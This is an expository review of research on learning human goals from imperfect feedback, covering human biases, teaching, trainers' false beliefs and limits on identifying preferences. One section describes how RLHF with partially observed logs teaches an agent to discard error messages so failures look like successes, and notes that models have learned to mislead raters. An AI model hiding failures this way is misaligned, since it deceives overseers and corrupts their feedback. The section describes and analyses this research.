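The patient student always walks to the bakery, so an agent that began with even odds on whether a biscuit would be welcome still has even odds afterwards. The impatient student's choice shows which is true. The agent wouldn't need to know this if it only had to copy the student, but it does need to know if the bakery closes.

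The agent can draw this conclusion only if it knows that the student is impatient. If it assumes the student is patient and sees them take the biscuit, it will conclude that the biscuit is worth at least 3.43, almost as much as the cake.

Random mistakes can be informative too. Suppose one option is worth θ, which is 1, 2 or 3, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always picks the first option, so the choice never reveals θ. Someone who follows the logistic model with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so the frequency of mistakes shows how much the person values the first option. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a family of such problems, a person's choice probabilities identify θ exactly. But an agent has to estimate those probabilities from individual choices, and it would need roughly 150 of them to tell a θ of 2 from a θ of 3 with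 a 5% chance of error. It must also know β, since doubling β has the same effect on the choices as doubling θ.

To find out how often biases help, Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a rational person values a state s:

V(s) = the highest expected value of r + γV(s′) over all available actions,

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Each bias alters one part of this equation. Lowering γ produces impatience, exaggerating the probability of good outcomes produces optimism, and replacing the highest value with a softer average produces random mistakes.

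The simulated people acted in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. The agent knew each person's exact bias and had to work out which of 64 reward functions that person was following. After 30 observed actions, seven of the eight biases had led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. Optimism was the most informative, and the only bias that didn't help was one that changes how people weigh gains and losses.

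Those results use the best setting for each bias. Many other settings made inference worse, particularly extreme ones, and real people's biases may not have the most helpful strength.

A driving simulation shows that behaviour can be informative even when it is bad. A driver wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the agent had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way whatever the weight, so the agent learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little and left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. This difference gave the agent about half of the information it needed to identify the weight. An agent could use such driving to learn the driver's priorities, but it should not copy it.

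Chan and colleagues also measured what happened when the agent wrongly assumed that people made only random mistakes. Its inferences could then be worse than its starting beliefs, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In many cases, an agent that assumed the right type of bias did better than one that assumed random mistakes, even if it misjudged the bias's strength. However, Chan and colleagues say that an agent needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it.

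### Examples chosen to teach

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. People already change their behaviour for a learner's benefit without training. A driving instructor, for instance, may turn their head to check a mirror far more obviously than when driving alone.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, studied teaching with games in which one person chooses examples and another has to infer a concept from them. In one game, the teacher had to convey the boundary of a rectangle by labelling points as inside or outside it. According to Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, teachers placed their points near the corners, and learners did better with these points only if they knew that someone had chosen them to be helpful. Learners did worse when the researchers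 told them that the same points were random.

A simpler case shows why the learner's belief about the teacher matters. A car park has ten spaces in a row, with one unbroken stretch reserved, and someone points out that spaces 3 and 7 are reserved. If the learner believes the person picked those two reserved spaces at random, the stretch could start at 1, 2 or 3 and end at 7, 8, 9 or 10, which leaves 12 equally good possibilities. If the learner believes the person was trying to mark the ends, the stretch must run from 3 to 7.

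Shafto and colleagues model a teacher as someone who prefers examples that would lead a learner to the right concept:

P(example | concept) ∝ P(learner infers the concept | example)^α.

At α = 0, the teacher picks examples at random, and as α grows, the teacher picks the most helpful ones more often. A learner who knows this can infer the concept from the example.

In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank apply the idea to a box with two buttons and a light. Bob, who knows how the box works, presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. The light might need only the left button, only the right button, or both. The learner's conclusion depends on why Bob pressed both.

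| Assumed reason for Bob's action | Chance he presses both if one button is enough | Chance he presses both if the light needs both | Learner's belief that the light needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| He acted at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.33 |
| He wanted the light on | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| He wanted to teach | 1/4 | 1 | 0.67 |

The last row assumes α = 1. If the left button is enough, pressing it alone would make the learner certain of the answer, while pressing both would leave the learner's belief in that answer at 1/3. Bob therefore presses both with probability (1/3) / (1 + 1/3), or 1/4. If teacher and learner keep reasoning about each other in this way, the learner's belief approaches 1.

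People also teach like this when they demonstrate a whole route. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty. All participants knew which colours were safe. Some earned points only for their own route, and others also earned the points of a partner who would watch them and then cross a different grid.

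Participants only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth between two colours. These routes waste steps, but a partner who sees them can work out which colours are safe. Ho and colleagues report that even standard algorithms, which assume a person is only doing the task, learned better from the people showing it.

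Teaching well is difficult. In Cakmak and Thomaz's *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, 24 people taught a robot the concept "house", meaning a pink triangle above a square of any colour. A perfect teacher needs five examples: two houses that differ in every irrelevant feature, such as size, and then three near-misses that each change one essential feature. Only six of the 24 people gave enough information to rule out every other concept, and they used about 11 examples on average. People were fairly good at choosing houses, but only about a third of their counterexamples were as informative as possible.

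Explaining the strategy helped people teach faster. In a follow-up with a simulated robot, people who learned the strategy needed 3.1 steps on average, including test questions, before the robot classified everything correctly. People who were only asked to be efficient needed 7.3. These averages leave out people whose robot never classified everything correctly, and each group had only ten people.

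### When an agent wrongly expects to be taught

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that assuming people choose informative examples can be riskier for an agent than assuming no teaching intent, even though the first assumption seems sensible if people do choose such examples. They call a robot literal if it assumes that a person is simply pursuing a goal, and pedagogic if it assumes that the person is trying to teach.

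In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, given that it may use the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers its belief that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking home, the pedagogic robot has become certain that grass is forbidden, even though the person would have taken the pavement half the time if it were allowed. A literal robot watching a teacher only draws a weaker conclusion than it could have.

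Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. Then

U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a person who is teaching. The second holds because teaching, by definition, does a literal robot no harm. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

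The proof assumes that the robot has exact models of both kinds of people. To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan had robots use the routes from Ho and colleagues' coloured grid to infer which colours were safe. With simulated teachers, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal one, as the theory predicts. With real people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate, but not significantly so. The literal robot was therefore at least as good a choice for both groups of participants.

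One reason is that people vary. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one at 90%, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

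Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's routes better did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting behaviour and inferring a goal are different problems, and illustrate this with nine observed actions:

| Person's goal | Action X | Action Y | Action Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives Y a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so a robot that starts out considering the goals equally likely learns nothing about the goal from Y. A less accurate model gives Y a probability of 2/3 under goal 2 and 1/3 under goal 1. It predicts actions worse, but after seeing Y the robot assigns goal 2 a probability of 2/3, which is correct for these data. The less accurate model helps because the robot is wrong to start with even odds. Goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1, and the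 model's error happens to compensate for that mistake.

Assuming that people intend to teach can still help an agent when its model of the teacher is based on how people actually teach. Ouyang and Frank asked people to teach text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by writing examples and counterexamples. People often gave a correct string followed by a near-miss, such as 12345 and then 1234. A learner that expected helpful examples generally outperformed one that didn't. In one case, this expectation raised accuracy from 0.25 to 0.80.

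This test was easier than Milli and Dragan's because the learner chose among only three candidate patterns each time, and its model of teachers drew on the same examples it then had to interpret. People mislabelled 6.6% of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors do more damage when a learner expects every example to be helpful.

Ho and colleagues found that standard algorithms learned more from people who were showing a task than from people who were just doing it, even though the algorithms did not assume that anyone was teaching. These results suggest that a designer can take less risk by asking people to teach while still having the agent interpret their behaviour literally.

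## What happens when the trainer is wrong about the world or about the agent?

A trainer who knows what they want, pays attention and never presses the wrong button can still teach an agent the wrong thing if they believe something false. They may be wrong about how the world works or what the agent can do, or they may have seen only part of what the agent did. The agent has little evidence that such feedback is wrong, because a settled false belief leads to the same mistake every time.

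### A safe floor that the trainer thinks is slippery

Suppose a robot carries drinks from the kitchen to the living room. It can cross a tiled hall in four steps or go around on carpet in eight. The robot loses 1 point for each step, because the trainer wants the drinks soon, and would lose 12 for a fall. It would never fall on the tiles, but the trainer thinks it has a 50% chance of falling there.

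| Route | True value | Value according to the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Across the tiles | −4 | −4 − 0.5 × 12 = −10 |
| Around on the carpet | −8 | −8 |

If the trainer's choices follow the logistic model with β = 1, they prefer the carpet 88% of the time. An agent that knows the tiles are safe, and assumes the trainer knows it too, can't attribute this preference to a fear of falling. If it also knows that each step carries a penalty of 1, it has to infer a penalty of 6 for crossing the tiles, as if the trainer were worried about scratches, and the trainer's misconception becomes part of the learned reward.

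More comparisons only make the estimate of 6 more precise. Unless the robot gets new feedback, it will keep avoiding the tiles after the trainer finds out they are safe. Because it has learned to avoid tiles and nothing about falls, it may also walk across a wet wooden floor.

An agent can do better if it knows what the trainer believes. If the trainer sees a 50% chance of a fall and F is the penalty for falling, the trainer's choices imply that −4 − 0.5F = −10, so F = 12. The agent then takes the short route because it knows that the robot won't fall. But the same choices would fit a trainer who sees a 10% chance of a fall with a penalty of 60. The agent therefore needs separate evidence about the belief or the goal, because choices alone may not reveal both.

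### Whether people's beliefs change their feedback

Researchers had long assumed that people's feedback reflects their beliefs about how the world works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this assumption with 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University. Participants helped an elf plan routes across a grid to reach a cookie without falling into holes. In one game they chose between two routes, in another they dragged points on a route to correct it, and in a third they placed obstacles that made the elf stop and plan again.

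The researchers showed everyone pictures of dry grass and of ice, then randomly assigned each person grassy or icy maps. They also randomly assigned people to read either that the ground was stable and the cliff edges completely safe, or that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal was the same for everyone. People never saw the elf walk a route, so they couldn't tell whether the description was true.

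People who read that the ground was safe gave feedback closer to the best routes for stable ground. The estimated effects add up to a shift of about one standard deviation (1.07 on grassy maps and 0.99 on icy ones). The researchers found no significant difference between the three games, so a designer can't expect to avoid the problem by switching from comparisons to corrections.

It is less clear how much of this shift came from a change in belief. Participants also rated how likely the elf was to slip near an edge. The effect through this rating was 0.59 with grass and 0.33 with ice, or about 56% and 33% of the total effect. A single question may measure belief poorly, or some participants may have followed the hint in the instructions regardless of their beliefs. The instructions were also blunter than most real misconceptions, and Shaheen and colleagues did not train an agent on the feedback.

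Shaheen and colleagues point out that watching the agent might not correct a trainer's mistaken beliefs. A trainer who thinks the tiles are slippery will stop the robot from crossing them, and so will never see it cross safely.

### Estimating the misconception

Researchers can find out what people believe by watching them do tasks whose goals are already known. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) developed this approach for people who control a machine themselves. For example, people often underestimate inertia, so someone may steer a spacecraft badly because they expect it to stop when the engine does. Their actions may still be nearly ideal under the physics they have in mind.

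The algorithm assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, but gives each action the value it would have if the person's beliefs were true. It then searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely, given the known rewards. It keeps these beliefs fixed and uses them to infer the person's goal in a new task.

One known task isn't enough to infer what someone believes about the effects of their actions. If they are trying to reach a flag on the left, anything they do is consistent with believing that every action leads straight to the flag. Adding a task with a flag on the right rules this out, because the same action can't lead straight to both. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs to ones that resemble the real physics.

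In a simulated grid, a standard method learned accurate rewards from misguided behaviour when it used the estimated beliefs, but failed when it assumed that people's beliefs were correct. Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. To help players, the system used these beliefs to infer where they were trying to go, then chose actions that would get them there. The method assumes that people's beliefs stay the same, so it suits practised users better than beginners who are still learning how a machine moves.

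Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, applies a similar idea to people who judge an agent's behaviour, and estimates their beliefs and goals together. The first of two methods, GeReL, assumes that a trainer has an ideal policy in mind, given what they want and what they believe, and rates a run by how well it matches:

rating = highest possible rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the trainer's ideal policy would have taken the agent's i-th action. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the run gets 43% of the highest rating. GeReL looks for the combination of beliefs and rewards that best predicts the ratings.

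In one simulation, the trainer wrongly believed that "up" moved the agent down and vice versa. Such a trainer rates "up" highly when the goal is below. An agent that knows what the button does, and assumes the trainer does too, will look for the goal at the top. Without its estimate of the trainer's beliefs, GeReL learned rewards that pointed the wrong way. Gong measured their distance from the true rewards as 26.7, compared with 12.2 for the full method.

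Gong also asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot could hold an umbrella, but might then spill the coffee. Some workers saw a humanoid robot and others saw a wheeled one. On a five-point scale, they thought the humanoid was more likely to spill (3.58 against 2.92), although Gong had designed it to be less likely to spill. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From the ratings, GeReL correctly inferred which robot people cared more about keeping dry, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. The result is encouraging, but the experiment tests only the direction of one difference between two groups of 12 people.

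The second method, PrefBias, learns from comparisons. Gong tested it against PEBBLE, a method that takes comparisons at face value, on a task in which a robot could reach its goal through an icy corridor or a sandy one. The robot could handle ice but might get stuck in sand. The simulated trainer believed ice was the problem. PEBBLE's agent found a nearly ideal route early, then got worse as it learned from the trainer to avoid the ice. With 800 comparisons, PrefBias learned to use the icy corridor and did as well as an agent given the true reward.

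PrefBias also did better than PEBBLE at making two simulated animals run or hop, but neither method did well at a version of Lunar Lander with an invisible wind. PrefBias starts by assuming that the trainer's beliefs are a distorted version of the truth. When Gong gave it random starting beliefs instead, it learned both the trainer's beliefs and the reward less accurately. It might therefore struggle with a trainer whose beliefs about the world are more fundamentally wrong.

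### What the trainer thinks the agent can do

A trainer also needs to know how capable the robot is, because a tiled floor may be safe for a steady robot but dangerous for a wobbly one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the trained car will drive precisely, but if it won't, a trainer who prefers that road is teaching the car to risk a fatal accident.

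One proposal is that people judge each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as they expect it to after training. It keeps the logistic model but replaces each clip's reward with the discounted sum of its advantages, calculated for the policy the trainer expects. The regret model calculates advantages for the best possible policy instead, and COACH uses the agent's current policy.

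Suppose a safe move earns 0, while a risky move leads to a position where the agent either wins 1 or loses 1. A trainer who expects the agent to win 80% of the time values the risky move at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and prefers it. If the trained agent wins only 30% of the time, the move is worth −0.4. Conversely, a trainer who expects a 30% win rate from an agent that would win 80% of the time will steer it away from a move worth 0.6.

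Dandekar and colleagues define a trainer's ideal belief about the agent as one that leads the trainer to give the labels that produce the best agent after training, given the clips available. If comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the agent can learn any policy, trainers should assume that it will behave perfectly. If the agent has limits, such as unreliable motors, they should judge by the best policy it can achieve.

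They also calculate how much a wrong belief can cost. Let δ be the gap between the trainer's estimate of one action's value and the ideal estimate. Then

value of the trained policy ≥ value of the best trained policy − δ/(1 − γ).

If δ is 0.5, the loss is at most 5 with γ = 0.9 and at most 50 with γ = 0.99. It will usually be much smaller, because an error does no harm unless it changes which action the trainer ranks first, and because these limits cover the worst case, in which the agent spends all its time in the situation the trainer misjudges. If the agent spends 2% of its discounted time there, the loss is at most 0.1 with γ = 0.9.

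The proof covers only single-step clips, trainers who make no accidental errors, and agents that follow every label. It also assumes that the ideal belief is an accurate estimate of how well the trained agent will do, although the definition requires only that the belief lead to the best labels.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated a less restricted case, with an agent on a seven-by-seven grid that had a reward of 200 at the goal and a penalty of 200 at each of two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random. Simulated trainers compared 100 routes, and each trainer assumed a particular rate of random moves. The table shows the average total reward after training.

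| Rate the trainer assumed | Agent never moves at random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In this grid, trainers did more harm by underestimating a good agent than by overestimating a bad one. Assuming the agent was perfect worked best for the two more reliable agents, but it taught the two less reliable ones to walk too close to the cliffs. This reduced performance by 0.37 when 30% of moves were random and by 1.09 when 50% were. Assuming that a perfect agent would move at random 30% of the time reduced performance by 6.21.

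Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences. Participants compared pairs of clips from a driving simulator, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, one watched it drift across lanes and crash, and one watched nothing. The researchers dropped 113 of 259 people after attention checks and analysed 46 people in each group.

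People who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had watched good driving did (p = 0.015). If one person is picked at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is the more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched nothing. The researchers counted only answers that participants were extremely confident about, so the effect on ordinary answers may be different. Participants who saw the crash also wrote more critical comments about the car's abilities, which suggests that their view of the car had changed, though the crash might also have made them wary of fast driving in general.

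More comparisons don't correct a trainer's false belief about the agent, since a trainer who underestimates it will keep choosing the detour. The trainer needs to know what the agent will be able to do once it is trained. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about known limits, such as a car's wide turning circle, or collecting comparisons in rounds and showing people the latest version of the agent in each round. Early in training, when the agent is clumsiest, seeing the latest version may make people too cautious about an agent that is about to improve.

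### When the trainer sees only part of what happened

Trainers often judge a result without seeing how the agent produced it. Someone who asks a chatbot to search the web, for instance, usually sees the answer but not most of the pages the chatbot read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what standard RLHF learns from such trainers. It assumes that a trainer who sees only part of a run judges it by the average value of what could have happened, weighting each possibility by how likely it seems.

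In one example, an agent is supposed to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card, while the trainer reads a log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an extra instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the trainer can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it, and skipping the installation is worth 0. The trainer thinks that only 10% of empty logs hide a failure, so they value an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

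| Policy | True average value | Average value according to the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 3 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.7 |

Standard RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. With β = 1, a trainer who compares the two kinds of failure prefers the hidden one 97% of the time, and collecting more comparisons does not correct this. The agent need not intend to deceive, because hiding errors wins more comparisons. Showing errors would look better to the trainer only if they believed that more than two-thirds of empty logs hide a failure. If trainers knew that the agent now hid every failure, they would value an empty log correctly, and hiding errors would lose its advantage.

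Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to trainers than the truly best policy does, and it leads them to overestimate its runs by more on average. The other failure they define is overjustification, in which trainers underestimate the agent's runs by less than they would the best policy's, but the agent achieves less. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole supervision meeting proving how hard they worked last week, leaving no time to plan the next one.

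They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It rests on an identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The learned policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. The last two terms must therefore add more to the learned policy's apparent value than to the best policy's, so trainers overestimate the learned policy by more, underestimate it by less, or both.

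Both failures can arise in a single task. Suppose an agent has to install NumPy, a Python library, and a normal installation writes to the log only if it fails. The agent can also write a long report that proves the installation succeeded, but the trainer would rather not read it. If the trainer suspects that an empty log means the agent did nothing, writing the report looks best. If the trainer takes an empty log as a sign of success, skipping the installation looks best, because it never produces an error.

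Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of simulated trainers in four versions of these tasks. Some agents were trained with standard RLHF, while others were given an exact model of what the trainer would believe after seeing each log.

| Task and chance of success | What the trainer believes about a log that doesn't mention the program | Standard RLHF | Agent that knows the trainer's beliefs |
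|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Installs and shows errors | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Skips it | Installs normally (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Writes the long report | Installs normally (best) |

Standard RLHF never found the best policy. In the second row, the agent attempts an installation that is very unlikely to succeed, because a suspicious trainer would mistake an empty log for a hidden failure. Knowing the trainer's beliefs corrected the policy in three of the four cases.

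The remaining case fails because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. The agent can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the trainer's choices. If the trainer considers them equally likely, rewards of 10 and 10 predict the same choices as rewards of 0 for success with errors showing and 20 for success with errors hidden. Even unlimited comparisons can't rule out the second pair, and an agent that learns it will hide errors. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result to luck.

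Where there is no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the estimated values. But a designer would still need a reasonable idea of what each trainer concludes from each log, and real logs can run to thousands of lines. This matters for language models too, and they cite experiments in which models learned to mislead their raters.

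A designer could instead pay some trainers to inspect everything the agent did, and combine their judgements with cheaper judgements based only on the log. Trainers could also question the agent about what it did, but this would help only if the agent reported what it knew. Lang and colleagues describe ensuring this as an unsolved problem.

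## Can an agent infer a trainer's goal and errors at the same time?

An agent can correct for a trainer's mistakes if it knows how the trainer makes them, and it can measure the mistakes if it knows what the trainer wants. Most methods start with one of these kinds of knowledge. SABL, for example, assumes an error rate, while Reddy and colleagues estimated people's beliefs from tasks with known goals. In everyday use an agent knows neither, and it can infer both from the same feedback only by making assumptions that the feedback can't confirm.

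### Learning what the signals mean

Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism*, describe a learner that treats everything a teacher does as ambiguous evidence of what the teacher wants. This includes demonstrations, presses of "good" and "bad" buttons, spoken comments, eye movements and even recordings of brain activity. The learner considers several possible goals and several interpretation hypotheses, which are guesses about how the teacher's goal produces each signal. It updates them together:

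P(goal, interpretation given the signals) ∝ P(goal) × P(interpretation) × P(signals given goal and interpretation)

Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf three times. The trainer presses a plus button the first time and does nothing the other two times. One kind of trainer presses plus after 90% of correct actions. Another kind rewards improvement and presses plus 90% of the time when the robot first gets something right, but only 20% of the time when it repeats the action. If the shelf is the wrong place, both press plus by mistake 10% of the time. The table shows how probable the three reactions are in each case.

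| What the plus button means | If the shelf is correct | If the shelf is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The action was good | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| The action was an improvement | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |

A robot that considers only the first meaning ends up with a probability of 0.10 that the shelf is correct. If it instead starts with all four combinations equally likely, that probability is 0.78, and the probability that the button means improvement is 0.88.

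A learner can also use a signal it understands to interpret one it doesn't. If it understands demonstrations fairly well, it can learn an easy task from them and then look back at the buttons the teacher pressed during that task. Since it now knows which actions were correct, it can work out what the presses meant and rely on them in a harder task. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that a learner could recognise failed demonstrations in the same way, by learning from an easy task what a teacher's face looks like after a failure.

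They define success by the teacher's informed preferences, meaning what the teacher would want after understanding everything the teacher considers relevant. For example, a teacher may be delighted with a clean flat but would object on learning that the cleaning had disturbed the neighbours. An agent that maximises approval gains by hiding the disturbance, whereas one that is designed to learn the teacher's informed preferences gains by revealing it, because the teacher's reaction is then better evidence of those preferences.

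The paper describes a problem and sketches algorithms for it, but doesn't present a tested system. In the first two of its seven stages, the learner can use ordinary probability because it knows in advance how likely each goal and each interpretation is. The later stages come closer to learning from a real teacher, and eventually there is no numerical measure of how well the learner has done.

### Preferences, false beliefs and temptation

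Someone who smokes every day may want to quit. An agent that treats departures from a person's wishes as random error will conclude that this person wants to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that can reach a different conclusion because it also accounts for false beliefs and temptation.

The model represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. The ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this reversal,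 because adding the same delay to both rewards multiplies their values by the same amount.

A naive planner doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a sophisticated planner does. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would probably have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started. Her route makes more sense if she preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

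The algorithm models many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, type of discounting and amount of random error, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route. Often several explanations remain plausible. For instance, if a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed.

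In a test with three routes, a person visited the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model, but a 27 to 23 split could have come from guessing. Stronger support comes from another experiment, in which 120 people rated explanations of single routes and gave the highest ratings to those involving temptation. Both experiments compare the model with other people's judgments, because the person in the example is fictional and has no true preference to check.

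The algorithm can infer so much from a few routes because it considers only a short list of possible human errors. Its parameter for random error ranges from purely random choice to perfect choice, so it cannot represent a person who tends to choose what they like least.

### Two trainers who give the same feedback

The button-press model behind SABL is the clearest example of why that restriction matters. Suppose there are only two actions, up and down, and one of them is the target. In the model, the trainer's reaction depends only on whether they judge the action correct, and they misjudge it with probability ε. The target and the error rate therefore affect the feedback only through that judgement.

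| Target | Error rate | Chance of judging "up" correct | Chance of judging "down" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | ε | 1 − ε | ε |
| Down | 1 − ε | 1 − ε | ε |

In the second row, "up" is the wrong action, so the trainer judges it correct only by mistake. This trainer makes mistakes with probability 1 − ε, so "up" is judged correct with the same probability as in the first row. If the two trainers also have the same habits of staying silent, they reward "up" with the same probability, (1 − ε)(1 − μ+), and every other reaction to either action is also equally likely from both.

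Every possible training history is therefore equally likely under both explanations. By Bayes' rule,

P(up, ε given feedback) / P(down, 1 − ε given feedback) = P(up, ε) / P(down, 1 − ε).

The right-hand side contains only the agent's starting beliefs, so feedback never changes the ratio. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on the target and believes there is a 99% chance that the trainer's error rate is 0.1 and a 1% chance that it is 0.9. The agent can't become more than 99% sure of the target, however long the training lasts.

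SABL learns with complete confidence because it assumes that ε is below one half. That assumption is reasonable in an easily judged task like the rat task. But a trainer with a false belief, like the one who thought the safe tiles were slippery, can be wrong most of the time about a particular choice. An agent that assumes ε is below one half will then learn the opposite of what the trainer would want if they knew the facts. Yamagata and colleagues' agent could recognise trainers who were usually wrong, but it also received the game's reward.

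More actions help only if the agent knows something about the goal. In the rat task, exactly one of four edges is correct. A trainer with an error rate of 0.9 would approve of the three wrong edges 90% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time. No trainer with one target and an error rate of 0.1 would do this, so the agent can infer the error rate from the feedback. If several edges could be acceptable, the agent can no longer do so, because a trainer who accepts one edge and errs 90% of the time gives the same feedback as one who accepts the other three and errs 10% of the time.

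### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem extends to all behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns what the person wants into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. In the button example, R is the target, π is the pattern of button presses, and the error rate is part of p. An agent that observes only π has to infer both p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows the whole policy π, so watching the person for longer can't help.

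Any reward function fits any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Consider someone who usually takes an umbrella when it rains but sometimes forgets it:

| What the person wants | How the person plans | What an agent would do to help |
|---|---|---|
| To stay dry | Sensibly, with lapses | Remind them to take the umbrella |
| To get wet | By usually doing the opposite of what would work | Hide the umbrella |
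| Nothing | By following fixed habits | Anything, since nothing matters to them |
| To do exactly what they do | By choosing the best action at each moment | Make sure they keep forgetting it on the same days |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour. An agent can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Applying an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons, each of which could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always presses the same one, it could lose 2 compared with the better choice. Tossing a coin reduces the largest possible average loss to 1, and no other strategy does better.

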